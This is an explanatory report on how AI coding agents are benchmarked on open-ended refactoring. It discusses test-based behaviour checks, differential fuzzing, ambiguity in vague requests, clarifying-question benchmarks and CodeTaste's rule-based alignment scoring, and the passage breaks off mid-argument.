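# Evaluating AI coding agents on open-ended refactoring

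## Refactoring and what a passing test suite shows

Refactoring is reorganising a program's code without changing what the program does. Programmers split long functions, merge duplicated ones, rename things and move code between files, mostly to make later changes easier. Coding agents, which are language models that read, edit and run code over many steps, can now do some of this work. Researchers measure how well they do it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Scoring is difficult when the request is only to "improve internal organisation", because many different results could be good and the benchmark's designers have to decide what counts as success.

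Under the usual definition, given in Martin Fowler's *Definition Of Refactoring* (2004), a refactoring makes software easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". In this small Python example, two functions add up prices and subtract a discount, which is 10% unless the caller gives another figure.

```python
def invoice_total(prices, discount=None):
    if discount is None:
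        discount = 0.10
    return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)

def quote_total(prices, discount=None):
    if discount is None:
        discount = 0.10
    return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)
```

The 10% rule appears in two places, and a programmer who changes one may forget to change the other. A refactoring moves the rule into its own function.

```python
def discounted_total(prices, discount=None):
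    if discount is None:
        discount = 0.10
    return sum(prices) * (1 - discount)

def invoice_total(prices, discount=None):
    return discounted_total(prices, discount)

def quote_total(prices, discount=None):
    return discounted_total(prices, discount)
```

Every call to `invoice_total` or `quote_total` returns the same number as before.

Duplication of this kind is a *code smell*, which Fowler defines as "a surface indication that usually corresponds to a deeper problem in the system" (quoted in Bergmann, 2026, *Code smells, explained*). A smell is a reason to look at the code, but some smelly code turns out to be fine. Beck and Fowler's catalogue has 24 entries, including Mysterious Name, Long Function and Large Class.

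William Opdyke's doctoral thesis, *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (1992), defines "the same behaviour" as producing the same outputs from the same inputs before and after the change. Anything inside the program may change. It is harder to decide what counts as an output. A rewritten function may run slower or word an error message differently, and a user can observe both. The Code Whisperer's *What Is Refactoring* describes the objection that almost any non-trivial change risks altering something observable, so strictly speaking nothing is a refactoring. Opdyke's thesis avoids a version of this problem by excluding programs that depend on how objects are laid out in memory. Evaluations of coding agents also have to decide which behaviour must stay the same, and in practice most count only the behaviour their tests check.

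### How benchmarks score a bug fix

An agent works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code. The language model issues edits and commands, and a program called the *harness* carries them out and returns the results to the model. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples of harnesses. When the agent stops, its changes form a *patch*, a list of lines to add and remove in each file. The benchmark then runs the project's *test suite* on the patched code. Each test calls some part of the code with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for the example above might check that `invoice_total([100, 50])` returns 135.

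Much of the scoring in this field follows *SWE-bench*, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). Its 2,294 tasks come from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 Python projects. Each task includes the change a human developer made to resolve the issue and the tests that came with that change. On average, 9.1 tests per task are fail-to-pass, meaning they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a subset of 500 tasks screened by developers, calls these PASS_TO_PASS tests because they pass both before and after the developer's change. The agent sees none of the tests, and its patch must pass all of them to solve the task. A partial repair gets no credit (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

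Under this scheme the fail-to-pass tests carry the whole burden of showing that the agent did something. An untouched repository fails them.

### The agent that does nothing

A pure refactoring has no fail-to-pass tests. It should leave behaviour unchanged, so tests of behaviour pass both before and after it. The SWE-bench pipeline excludes such changes because Jimenez and colleagues, who began with about 90,000 submitted changes, discarded every candidate that did not turn at least one test from failing to passing. A refactoring could pass this filter if the developer had also renamed a function and updated the tests to call the new name, but then the tests would reward an agent for guessing the name.

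If a benchmark drops fail-to-pass tests but keeps the rest of the scheme, an agent that changes nothing gets full marks. Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) report this case for *CODETASTE*, a benchmark of 100 large refactorings from open-source projects. The untouched code scores 100% on the tests and 0% on alignment, which measures agreement with a human developer's change.

Both numbers follow from the design of the evaluation. Thillen and colleagues set the pass mark partly by running the tests on the untouched code, and they kept only the structural checks that the untouched code fails. But the human developer's patch also scores 100% on the tests, so the test score alone can't distinguish a refactoring across dozens of files from no change at all.

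So an evaluation has to establish both that the agent preserved the program's behaviour and that it improved the structure. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in their survey, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, where they say that refactoring needs a structural objective in addition to preserving behaviour. An agent can meet either requirement without the other, since it preserves behaviour if it changes nothing, and it can produce a well-organised program that computes the wrong totals.

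### Regressions, flaky tests and untested behaviour

Existing tests are a good way to catch a *regression*, which is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work. Human programmers also rely on tests for this, and Fowler describes refactoring as a series of small steps with frequent testing to detect mistakes. A benchmark, however, usually tests only the final patch, which may run to thousands of lines.

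A *flaky* test passes on one run and fails on the next although nobody has changed the code, perhaps because it depends on timing or a network connection. Requiring every test to pass would therefore penalize agents at random. Thillen and colleagues run the test suite five times on the original code and five times on the human developer's version. An agent's patch must have at least as many passes as the lowest count from these runs, and no more failures than the highest. This is sensible, but because the rule compares totals rather than individual tests, a patch that breaks one test can still be accepted if a flaky test happens to pass on that run.

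A good refactoring can also fail tests. If an agent deletes `quote_total` and makes every caller use `discounted_total`, a test that calls `quote_total` will crash. The program's behavior may still be unchanged by Opdyke's definition, since the program as a whole gives the same outputs. The patch is at fault if anyone outside the project relied on the old name; otherwise, the test is.

The larger gap is behaviour that no test exercises. Suppose an agent, while tidying the example, shortens the check for a missing discount to `discount = discount or 0.10`. The new line reads well, but Python's `or` treats zero as missing, so a customer with a discount of 0 now gets 10% off, and `invoice_total([100, 50], 0)` returns 135 instead of 150. A test suite that covers only the default and a discount of 50% still passes.

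Opdyke's thesis describes a worse case, in which the edit looks trivial. A class inherits a function F1 from its parent class and has its own function F2. A programmer renames F2 to F1. The program still compiles, but a third function in the class, which used to call the inherited F1, now calls the renamed one. To prevent such errors, Opdyke gave each refactoring *preconditions*, which a tool checks before it makes the edit. For a few refactorings, some preconditions are undecidable, meaning that no program can check them correctly in every case. Guaranteeing that behavior stays the same is even harder in languages such as Python, where what a name refers to is often determined only while the program runs. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) traces this difficulty through earlier research.

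A language model that rewrites code freely offers no such guarantee, so researchers tend to rely on tests. *From Human to Machine Refactoring* (2026), for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o refactor a set of Python classes ten times. Eight in ten refactorings passed all their unit tests in every run, which the study takes as confirmation that most of them kept the original behaviour.

### Running old and new code on the same inputs

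Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used *differential fuzzing* to measure how far off that inference can be. A program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, the old and new code both run on each, and any difference in output proves that behaviour has changed. The old code supplies the expected outputs, so nobody has to write them in advance.

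Dristi and Dwyer took 364 short Python problems with known solutions from three standard collections, HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. They asked six models to rewrite each solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, and told them to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. This gave 4,368 refactorings, of which 3,538 remained after they removed those that timed out or failed to compile. They ran each remaining refactoring on 2,000 generated inputs if it was a single function and 1,000 if it was a whole program. They counted its behavior as changed if its output differed from the original's on any input.

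| Collection | Tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Behaviour changed | Changed, but passed every existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 (20.7% of the changed) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 (22.4%) |
| All three | | 3,538 | 933 (26.4%) | 202 (21.7%) |

The share of refactorings that changed behaviour ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Mistral's Codestral. It was roughly 26% both for simplification and for optimisation for speed, which is a little surprising because simplification usually calls for shallower edits. The existing tests missed just over a fifth of the refactorings that changed behaviour.

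More tests per problem did not help much. APPS has seven times as many as MBPP, but its tests missed slightly more. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests follow the same paths through the code. The APPS programs are also more complex, so there may be more ways to go wrong in them.

The 21.7% is the share of broken refactorings that passed their tests. The share of passing refactorings that were broken is lower. If the 2,605 refactorings that matched the original on every generated input also passed their tests, as one would expect, then 202 of 2,807 passing refactorings, or about 7%, had changed behaviour. In this setting, a passing suite was decent evidence that a refactoring had preserved behaviour.

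It is uncertain how much of this applies to coding agents. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and each had a single attempt and could not run the code and correct itself, so the 26% is probably a poor guide to how current agents perform. The miss rate may carry over better because it depends more on the tests than on the models, though it also depends on the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Half of the tasks were speed optimisation, which many programmers would not call refactoring. The study may also have undercounted errors, since two versions of a program can agree on all 2,000 fuzzing inputs and differ on the next. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that results may be worse on large codebases than on their short examples, and say that this needs further study.

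The method is also hard to scale to a whole repository, because it needs old and new pieces of code that accept the same input, and large refactorings often split functions or change their arguments. An easier option is to inspect the new code without running it. *REFINE* (2026) checks whether features such as public method signatures and exception handling survive a refactoring. Between 81.8% and 90.0% of outputs passed its combined check, depending on the model, but only 57.1% kept their critical assert and fail calls, the statements that stop a program when something is wrong. *REFINE* describes these checks as proxies for equivalence, not proofs of it.

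### No failing test for poor structure

Better tests and more fuzzing would reduce the doubt about behaviour, but they wouldn't show whether the structure had improved, because an agent that changes nothing passes all of them. Opdyke noted in a 1992 thesis that a refactoring can be perfectly safe and fail to improve the design, and that arbitrary refactorings are more likely to corrupt a design than to improve it. According to Opdyke, an improvement leaves units of code that correspond to meaningful abstractions, and what counts as meaningful depends on the application and the designer. Opdyke concluded that a tool could apply refactorings correctly but could not decide which ones to apply. Coding agents now make that decision whenever someone gives them a vague request.

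Beck and Fowler also decline to give precise criteria for when to refactor, because in their view "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition".

One could still try to write a fail-to-pass test for structure. In the discount example, a script could check that 0.10 appears only once in the file. The old code fails this check and the refactored code passes it, but so does a version that stores 0.10 in a named constant and leaves the two functions still duplicated. Some programmers would be content with the constant, and others would say it misses the problem. Somebody has to decide which version is better before writing a check that only that version passes.

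## What an open request leaves undecided

A request to "improve internal organisation" can be open for three reasons. The requester may have one change in mind but not have said which. The requester may be equally content with two or more structures, although the code can have only one of them. Or the people who will judge the result may want different things from it.

The duplicated discount rule could involve all three. The owner may have already decided to move the rule into a shared function and forgotten to say so, and one more sentence in the request would settle that. The owner may not care whether the function then goes in the billing file or the pricing file. The programmers who disagree about the named constant do care, because one wants a single place to edit the rate and the other wants no repeated logic.

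It is often hard to tell from a finished patch whether the developer weighed the alternatives and rejected them or never thought of them.

### One change in mind

CodeTaste includes a task from Bytebase, an open-source tool for managing databases. The whole request is "Refactor routing system". Routing code decides which page or function handles a given web address, and Bytebase has routing code in both its server, written in Go, and its browser interface, built with the JavaScript framework Vue.

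The human developer changed 51 files on the browser side. The developer added `_ROUTE_` to the names of the constants that identify pages, replaced hard-coded page names with shared constants, and updated the sidebar to use them. The developer also added a reusable icon for webhooks, which few people would infer from the request.

Thillen and colleagues report that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 instead restructured the routing on the server, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed in the browser code but removed an old method for building page addresses. Both agents satisfied 0% of the structural checks taken from the human change. Their scores stayed at 0% when they wrote a plan first, and when a model that knew the answer picked the closest of several plans. Both satisfied 100% of the checks when given a detailed description of the refactoring.

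The agents were evidently able to do the work, so they failed mostly because of the missing information. The 0% result is not evidence that their changes were bad. Thillen and colleagues call these changes orthogonal to the human refactoring, but such changes can still make the routing easier to work with.

A short request can still leave little undecided. Another CodeTaste task, from the Go project gqlgen, reads "Modernize type declarations across the codebase". The intended change was clear from the code, because Go had recently introduced `any` as a shorter name for `interface{}` and the project still used the old form everywhere. GPT-5.2 replaced every occurrence, as the human developer had, and satisfied all the checks.

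### Two good layouts for one shop

An open request can leave a choice undecided even when the agent has nothing further to find out. Suppose a small online shop has three features: a catalogue, a basket and payment. Each feature has one file that draws the web pages, one that applies rules such as prices and stock limits, and one that reads and writes the database. All nine files are in a single folder, and the owner asks an agent to improve how the code is organised. The agent could group the files by technical layer or by feature.

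```text
BY LAYER                       BY FEATURE

shop/                          shop/
  pages/                         catalogue/
    catalogue_pages.py             catalogue_pages.py
    basket_pages.py                catalogue_rules.py
    payment_pages.py               catalogue_storage.py
  rules/                         basket/
    catalogue_rules.py             basket_pages.py
    basket_rules.py                basket_rules.py
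    payment_rules.py               basket_storage.py
  storage/                       payment/
    catalogue_storage.py           payment_pages.py
    basket_storage.py              payment_rules.py
    payment_storage.py             payment_storage.py
```

Suppose the owner wants each future job to touch as few folders as possible. Accepting gift vouchers means editing the three payment files, which are in one folder in the feature layout and three in the layered one. Switching to another database means editing the three storage files, which are in one folder in the layered layout and three in the feature one. If the owner expects both kinds of job about equally often, the layouts tie, even if everyone accepts the standard and applies it correctly.

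The agent can't compromise by mixing the two layouts either. If it groups the payment files by feature and leaves the other six by layer, anyone looking for a file has to remember which rule applies where.

### The argument against a single reference

Suppose a benchmark's designers grade the shop task by comparing each result with one human developer's layout. The argument that this is unfair has four premises.

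1. The request and the repository leave at least two layouts that are equally good.
2. The layouts are incompatible, so a result that fully matches one of them differs from the other.
3. A grader with a single reference gives higher scores to results that are closer to it.
4. A fair grader gives equally good results equal scores.

Whether the designers choose the feature layout or the layered layout as the reference, the grading is unfair because an equally good result that uses the other layout gets a lower score.

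Premise 2 is plainly true of the shop. Premise 3 is less certain, because a grader could check only what the two layouts have in common, such as the nine files no longer sharing a folder. But checks that depend less on the chosen reference also let more poor results pass. This one would accept both layouts and also one that sorted the files alphabetically into three folders.

A benchmark averages results over many tasks, so an agent's good and bad luck on individual tasks may even out. Premise 4 could then be too strict for comparing two agents, but only if both are equally likely to share the preferences of the developers whose changes became references. An agent that habitually organises code by layer will score badly on a sample of projects whose developers prefer to organise by feature, however well it refactors the code.

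Averaging over many tasks doesn't correct the absolute score either. Suppose every task has two equally good layouts, the human developer picked one at random, and a mismatch scores 0. An agent that always produces a flawless version of one of the two layouts will average 50%. With four good layouts per task, it will average 25%. Nobody knows how many good answers a typical open task has, and Thillen and colleagues say they cannot predict a realistic upper bound for how closely even a human would match the original change. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a low score is due to poor judgement.

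### Conventions, history and plans

A working developer would probably dispute premise 1. Real projects have conventions, a history and planned work, and these often give a reason to choose one layout over the other. Shtern and Tzerpos (2012), in *Clustering Methodologies for Software Engineering*, list several places to look for a system's intended structure, including its folders, version history, release notes and the division of work among its developers. They cite Melvin Conway's observation that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. If one team at the shop looks after payment and another looks after the catalogue, the feature layout lets each team work in its own folder. If programmers have added forty features in the past year and never changed the database, that also favours the feature layout.

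I think this objection succeeds for many tasks.

 

One CodeTaste task is to update the mocking library in the test suite of the AWS command-line tool. A mocking library replaces parts of a program with stand-ins during tests. The human developer made the new library available through the project's own test modules and had the test files import it from there. Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the 178 test files but imported the library directly from Python, and satisfied only 15.6% of the checks. A project convention can thus require one of two approaches that are both good practice in general. Departing from the convention may not deserve such a low score, and Thillen and colleagues call the penalty "a bit harsh".

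The objection also depends on evidence that an agent may not have. CodeTaste removes each repository's commit history and blocks network access so that agents cannot look up the human solution. This is reasonable, but it also prevents agents from seeing which files developers tend to change together. Developers' plans are even harder to find, since they may exist only in an issue tracker or in somebody's head.

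Even with full access, the evidence can conflict. The shop's history may be a reason to organise the code by feature, while next month's database migration is a reason to organise it by layer. Shtern and Tzerpos warn that documentation is often outdated, so it may describe a structure that the developers have abandoned. Existing conventions are an especially poor guide, because a request to improve the organisation may be a request to depart from them. Premise 1 is therefore true of some tasks and false of others, and a benchmark's designers would have to check each task to know which.

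### How far developers agree about bad code

Research on code smells gives some reason to doubt that developers share a standard for good structure, though much of the evidence is indirect. Without a shared standard, evaluation designers can't rely on a few developers to judge which results are better.

*Crowdsmelling* (2020), which uses developers' collective judgements to detect smells, treats the definition of a smell as subjective, so teams rather than individuals made the final decisions. This gives steadier labels but hides any disagreement within a team. *Less is More* (2016) compares lists of important smells from developers, textbooks and tools, and finds that they can differ. It warns that one developer's strong belief in a smell need not carry over to other developers or projects. However, an earlier study and a survey of developers agreed that very few smells are urgent enough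 to require reorganising the code.

Some studies report much higher agreement, but on narrower questions. In *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022), two researchers read code review comments from the OpenStack and Qt projects and judged whether each one concerned a smell. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They only had to agree on what the reviewers were discussing, which is easier than agreeing that the code was bad.

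*GLITCH* (2022) reports that at least two raters agreed on 94% to 99% of the lines where someone had found a security smell in a configuration script. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because two raters who both missed a smell that a third had found would count as agreeing on the label "none".

*Smells Depend on the Context* (2026) is about issue trackers, the systems in which teams record bugs and planned work, but it comes closer to the decision that a refactoring agent faces. Researchers interviewed practitioners about 31 "smells", or supposed signs of trouble, in these trackers. Each had been seen by at least some participants. But when the researchers asked whether the smells were a problem, 98 of the 290 comments, about a third, amounted to "no" or "it depends". People can agree that a pattern is present but disagree about whether to act on it.

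None of these studies measures how often two developers, given the same repository and the same vague request, would choose the same refactoring. Readers would want that figure beside an agent's score on an open task.

### Reference structures made by experts

Researchers in *architecture recovery* have worked on a similar problem for decades. They write programs that read a large system's source code and group its files into components. To judge a grouping, they usually compare it with an expert's, which they call an authoritative decomposition or a ground-truth architecture.

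Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2012), in *A Framework for Obtaining the Ground Truth in Architectural Recovery*, describe how to produce a ground-truth architecture. A "recoverer" drafts a grouping of the code using a tool and knowledge of the application, and a "certifier" who knows the system suggests corrections. Garcia, Krka and colleagues (2013), in *Obtaining Ground-Truth Software Architectures*, report doing this for four open-source systems. They limited the certifiers' work because engineers who know a system that well have little time to spare.

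Building a reference architecture is slow. Lutellier, Chollak and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Impact of Code Dependencies on Software Architecture Recovery Techniques*, cite an average of 107 hours per system for programs of 70,000 to 280,000 lines. Their own reference for the Chromium browser, which has about ten million lines, took two years of meetings and emails with Chromium's developers. They began by showing one developer a grouping produced by an algorithm, and he told them most of the groups made no sense. One of Chromium's main developers certified the final version.

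A "ground truth" of this kind is a well-informed person's view of the system. Lutellier and colleagues acknowledge that "experts might disagree". Shtern and Tzerpos say that a system may have several equally valid decompositions, so a score against one expert's grouping applies only to that grouping. They advise researchers to compare results with every authoritative decomposition available. This would solve the problem of relying on a single reference if the collection included all the good answers, but each decomposition takes 107 hours to produce, so few systems are likely to have more than one.

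*MoJo* (Tzerpos and Holt, 1999) measures the distance between two groupings of files as the smallest number of Move and Join operations that turns one into the other. A Move takes one file out of its group and puts it in another group or a new one. A Join merges two groups. No operation splits a group, so splitting one means moving files out one at a time.

Suppose the reference uses the feature layout and the agent's result uses the layered layout. Each layer folder holds one file from each feature. The shortest conversion turns `pages` into the catalogue folder, `rules` into the basket folder and `storage` into the payment folder. One file stays in each folder and the other two move, so the distance is 3 × 2 = 6 Moves.

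A later measure, MoJoFM, turns the distance into a percentage:

`MoJoFM = (1 − distance to the reference / largest possible distance to the reference) × 100%`

For these nine files the largest possible distance is also 6, so the layered result scores 0%. The original folder with all nine files in it also scores 0%, because every file except the three catalogue files would have to move. An agent that carefully organised the shop by layer therefore gets the same score as one that did nothing.

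Lutellier and colleagues also use a measure called a2a, for "architecture to architecture". It counts the changes to files and groups needed to turn one structure into the other, divides that count by the number of operations needed to build both from nothing, and subtracts the result from 1. Building either three-folder layout takes 21 operations: 3 to create the groups, 9 to add the files and 9 to put them in place. The layered result is 6 moves from the reference, so it scores 1 − 6/42, or 86%. The untouched folder takes 19 operations to build and is 8 changes from the reference, because two groups also have to be created, so it scores 1 − 8/40, or 80%.

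| Result, compared with the feature layout | MoJo distance | MoJoFM | a2a |
|---|---|---|---|
| By feature | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| By layer | 6 | 0% | 86% |
| All nine files in one folder | 6 | 0% | 80% |

Both measures score the layered layout below the reference, even though it is equally good. *Software Architecture Recovery with Information Fusion* (2023) identifies general weaknesses in both. Scores on a2a vary little, so a structure very unlike the reference may still score well. MoJoFM favours structures with many small groups, because merging two groups counts as one operation however many files they contain.

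In two of the five systems that Lutellier and colleagues studied, the project's existing folders came closer to the expert's grouping than any algorithm did. The folders scored 63% on MoJoFM for Hadoop, where the best algorithm scored 41%, and 88% for ArchStudio, where the best algorithm scored 78%. This is not very surprising, since the experts were describing the system as it stood. A refactoring agent has to decide how the system should be organized, and experts probably have more room to disagree about that.

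Link, Behnamghader and colleagues (2019) also object, in *The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance*, that researchers in one earlier comparison ran each algorithm with different numbers of groups and kept the version that best matched the expert's grouping. Someone who needs the algorithm has no expert grouping to match, so the published scores overstate how well it would work for that person.

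### Asking instead of guessing

A contractor given the request "Refactor routing system" would probably ask what the client meant. Two recent benchmarks test whether coding agents do the same, although neither is about refactoring.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a vaguer summary of each task in SWE-bench Verified. They tested six models with the full text, with the summary alone, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full text and could answer questions. Asking questions improved results by up to 74% over the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its full-text performance, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%. But these gains came when the instructions required the models to ask questions. Without such instructions, the models rarely asked any.

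Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) left the decision to the agent in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in database queries, and created three to five gaps in each by removing, blurring or contradicting requirements. Many of the gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague supplies the missing detail if a question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies that it is irrelevant. The table gives the software engineering results, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

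| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The design partly explains the collapse, because an agent has to close every gap to solve a task. An agent that finds each gap with a probability of 35%, independently of the others, will find all four gaps in a typical task only 1.5% of the time. The last column is therefore a better measure of how well the models ask questions, but its values are still low. They may improve, since Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it also solved more tasks.

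Asking questions also burdens the user. Trinh and colleagues score agents on both the share of gaps they find and the share of their questions that are relevant. In their example, an agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. In a refactoring that spans 51 files, settling every detail could take the user as much work as writing the full description.

On the Bytebase task, asking one question would have helped only a little. If Sonnet 4.5 had asked whether the user meant the server or the browser, it would have avoided the server. GPT-5.2 was already working in the browser code and still passed none of the checks, so it would have needed to ask what was wrong with the routing there.

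The shop's owner is harder to question, because there may be no hidden answer. An owner who has never thought about folders might have no opinion on whether to organize them by layer or by feature, but may well know that gift vouchers come before the new database, so it would be more useful to ask what work is coming next. Asking who will maintain the code and what they find difficult about it can similarly supply a missing standard. Some owners will still have no preference, and neither benchmark covers that case. Trinh and colleagues require every gap to have a single unambiguous resolution, and the simulated user in Ambig-SWE can only repeat what is in the original text. If the owner would accept either layout, the agent should choose one and proceed, and the grader has to accept both.

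## A human developer's change as the reference answer

CodeTaste uses the change a developer made to the project as the only reference for each task. Thillen and colleagues searched open-source projects for large refactorings, restored each project to its state just before the change, and asked agents to redo the refactoring. An agent's score depends on whether the tests still pass and how closely the new structure matches the developer's.

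### From commits to tasks

A *commit* is a recorded change to a repository, with a short message from its author. Thillen and colleagues ran the same search four times on public data from GitHub, which hosts open-source projects. Three runs covered merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers accepted) from 2023, 2024 and 2025. The fourth used a separate collection of GitHub data.

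Each run began with a keyword search for commits that edited at least 45 files in projects with at least 90 stars. The search excluded commits with words such as "fix" or "lint" in the message. Words such as "deduplicate" and "reorganize" counted in a commit's favour, and these had to outnumber weaker signs of other work by at least two to one. The search kept the top 5,000 commits.

A second filter removed deleted repositories, documentation changes and changes of extreme size, some of which contained a whole folder of installed software. It also ranked patches by how well they compress. A patch that makes the same replacement 500 times compresses to a very small size, so simple search-and-replace changes ranked at the bottom. About 1,000 commits remained, including some mechanical changes such as gqlgen's switch from `interface{}` to `any`.

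A small language model then scored each commit's message and patch. A patch gained points for looking like a refactoring and for complexity, and lost points for mixing in new features, altering behaviour or making trivial edits. The patch score counted three times as much as the message score. The 160 highest-scoring commits from each run, 640 in all, moved to the next stage.

A candidate could become a task only if its tests ran. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent, had 90 minutes and $5 to install whatever the project needed and write a script that ran the tests within 15 minutes. The project had to have at least ten tests, and at least 30% of them had to pass both before and after the human change. The 30% threshold is low, and a test that already fails can't reveal a regression. The benchmark has 100 tasks with working environments, from 87 repositories in six programming languages.

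Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the task descriptions. It read the commit message, the discussion around the change, any linked issues and the patch, and wrote a detailed description averaging about 1,900 characters. It then shortened each description to an open request averaging 38 characters. Thillen and colleagues checked all the open requests by hand to make sure none revealed the refactoring.

In CodeTaste's tasks, the human developer changed 91.5 files and edited 2,605 lines on average. A few very large tasks raise these averages, and the medians are 73 files and 1,515 lines. The tasks are still far larger than those in RefactorBench, an earlier benchmark whose tasks change 4.3 files on average. Thillen and colleagues report that CodeTaste checks the agent's work with an average of 1,638 tests and 81 static analysis rules.

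### Rules written without seeing the patch

CodeTaste compares an agent's work with the reference patch using static analysis rules, which are patterns that a program called OpenGrep searches for in the code without running it. Comparing line by line would be simpler, but two programmers who make the same improvement rarely type the same lines.

Each rule is either *additive* or *reductive*. An additive rule describes something the refactoring introduced, so it must match at least one place in the human developer's version and nothing in the old code. A reductive rule describes something the refactoring removed, so it must match at least one place in the old code and nothing in the developer's version.

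For example, suppose the reference patch for the duplicated discount rule from the start of this report is the version that moves the shared logic into `discounted_total`. In the first pattern below, `$F` stands for any function.

| Pattern to search for | Matches in old code | Matches in reference | Valid rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return $F(prices, discount)` | 0 | 2 | Additive |
| `return discounted_total(prices, discount)` | 0 | 2 | Additive |
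| `if discount is None`, anywhere | 2 | 1 | No |
| `if discount is None`, inside `quote_total` | 1 | 0 | Reductive |

The third pattern fails because the shared function still contains one copy of the check. The first two patterns both qualify, but an agent that named its shared function `apply_discount` would satisfy the first and fail the second.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules too. Thillen and colleagues gave it only the detailed task description and the old code, so that it wouldn't copy incidental details of the human change. When Sonnet proposes a rule, the system counts the rule's matches before and after the human change. It accepts the rule if it meets the conditions, and otherwise gives the reason for rejecting it. If a rule nearly qualifies, the system also shows Sonnet a place in the code that keeps it from qualifying, so that Sonnet can add an exception.

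The separation is incomplete because the model that wrote the description had seen the patch. The description of a task from Boa, a JavaScript engine, names the new `Stack` type and several of its methods. An agent that reads this can easily write rules that require those names.

Still, rules allow much more variation than a line-by-line comparison. They ignore formatting, can use placeholders such as `$F` to match different names, and can follow values through a file. In one of CodeTaste's examples, a rule matches code that reads a colour from a theme. It finds code that reads `theme.colors.primary` directly, and also code that first stores `theme.colors` in a variable and then reads `primary` from it, because OpenGrep tracks what the variable holds.

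Rules for the same task can overlap heavily. The system rejects a new rule as redundant only if both it and an existing rule match more than 95% of the lines that either matches. So one decision by an agent, such as where to import something from, can determine the results of many rules at once.

### From rules to scores

CodeTaste combines the tests and the rules as follows.

```text
PASS       = 1 if enough tests pass and not too many fail,
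             otherwise 0

IFR+       = additive rules that match somewhere / all additive rules
IFR-       = reductive rules that match nowhere / all reductive rules
IFR        = (share of rules that are additive  × IFR+)
           + (share of rules that are reductive × IFR-)

alignment  = PASS × IFR

precision  = (added lines that match an additive rule
              + removed lines that match a reductive rule)
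           / all added and removed lines
```

The thresholds for PASS come from the repeated test runs on the original code and the human version. The instruction-following rate (IFR) is the share of all rules that the result satisfies, because the formula weights the two parts by their number of rules.

Suppose a task has 81 rules, the average number, of which 18 are additive and 63 are reductive. An agent's result satisfies 9 of the additive rules and 21 of the reductive ones, so its IFR+ is 50%, its IFR- is 33%, and its IFR is 30/81, or 37%. The alignment score is also 37% if the tests still pass, but zero if they regress. An agent that carries out the whole refactoring but breaks one reliable test can therefore get the same alignment score as an agent that does nothing.

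Precision is the share of a patch's changed lines that match the rules for the intended refactoring. If an agent adds 600 lines, of which 210 match additive rules, and removes 400, of which 190 match reductive rules, its precision is 400/1,000, or 40%. The practical maximum is below 100%, because every refactoring includes lines that no rule covers. The human developers' own patches reach only 48.5%, according to Thillen and colleagues. On open tasks, precision depends on the reference just as IFR does, since it counts every line of a different but equally good refactoring as unrelated.

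### Filtering out arbitrary requirements

In their March 2026 preprint, Thillen and colleagues reported an average of 93 rules per task, about 30 additive and 63 reductive. They acknowledged that some rules require elements with particular names, which an agent on the open track could only guess. They compared how often GPT-5.2 satisfied additive and reductive rules, and estimated that the need to guess names affects roughly half of the additive rules.

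The version of CodeTaste published at ICML adds a filter that uses a language model to find and drop rules enforcing arbitrary choices. This lowers the average to 81 rules. Most of the dropped rules were probably additive, because a reductive rule can usually describe the old code without mentioning anything the developer invented.

To audit the filter, a human judged 30 rules and agreed with the model on 24. The model had kept 19 of the 30, and the human considered 5 of those restrictive. The human would have kept 1 of the 11 rules the model rejected.

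| | Human: acceptable | Human: restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept the rule | 14 | 5 |
| Model dropped the rule | 1 | 10 |

The model was right about almost every rule it dropped, but it kept a third of the restrictive rules. In a sample of 19 kept rules, 26% were restrictive. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a tenth to a half.

Rules that enforce arbitrary choices, such as names, can explain only a small part of the agents' low alignment scores. If 26% of a task's rules were of this kind, an agent that guessed all of them wrong but otherwise carried out the same refactoring as the human would still satisfy about 74% of the rules. The best agent in the evaluation averages about 8% alignment when it goes straight to work on open tasks. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from agents that chose a different refactoring, left theirs unfinished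 or broke the tests.

### From agreement to quality

A high alignment score shows that an agent's result resembles what one developer did. Concluding from this that the refactoring is good requires an argument of roughly the following form.

1. The human change made the code better.
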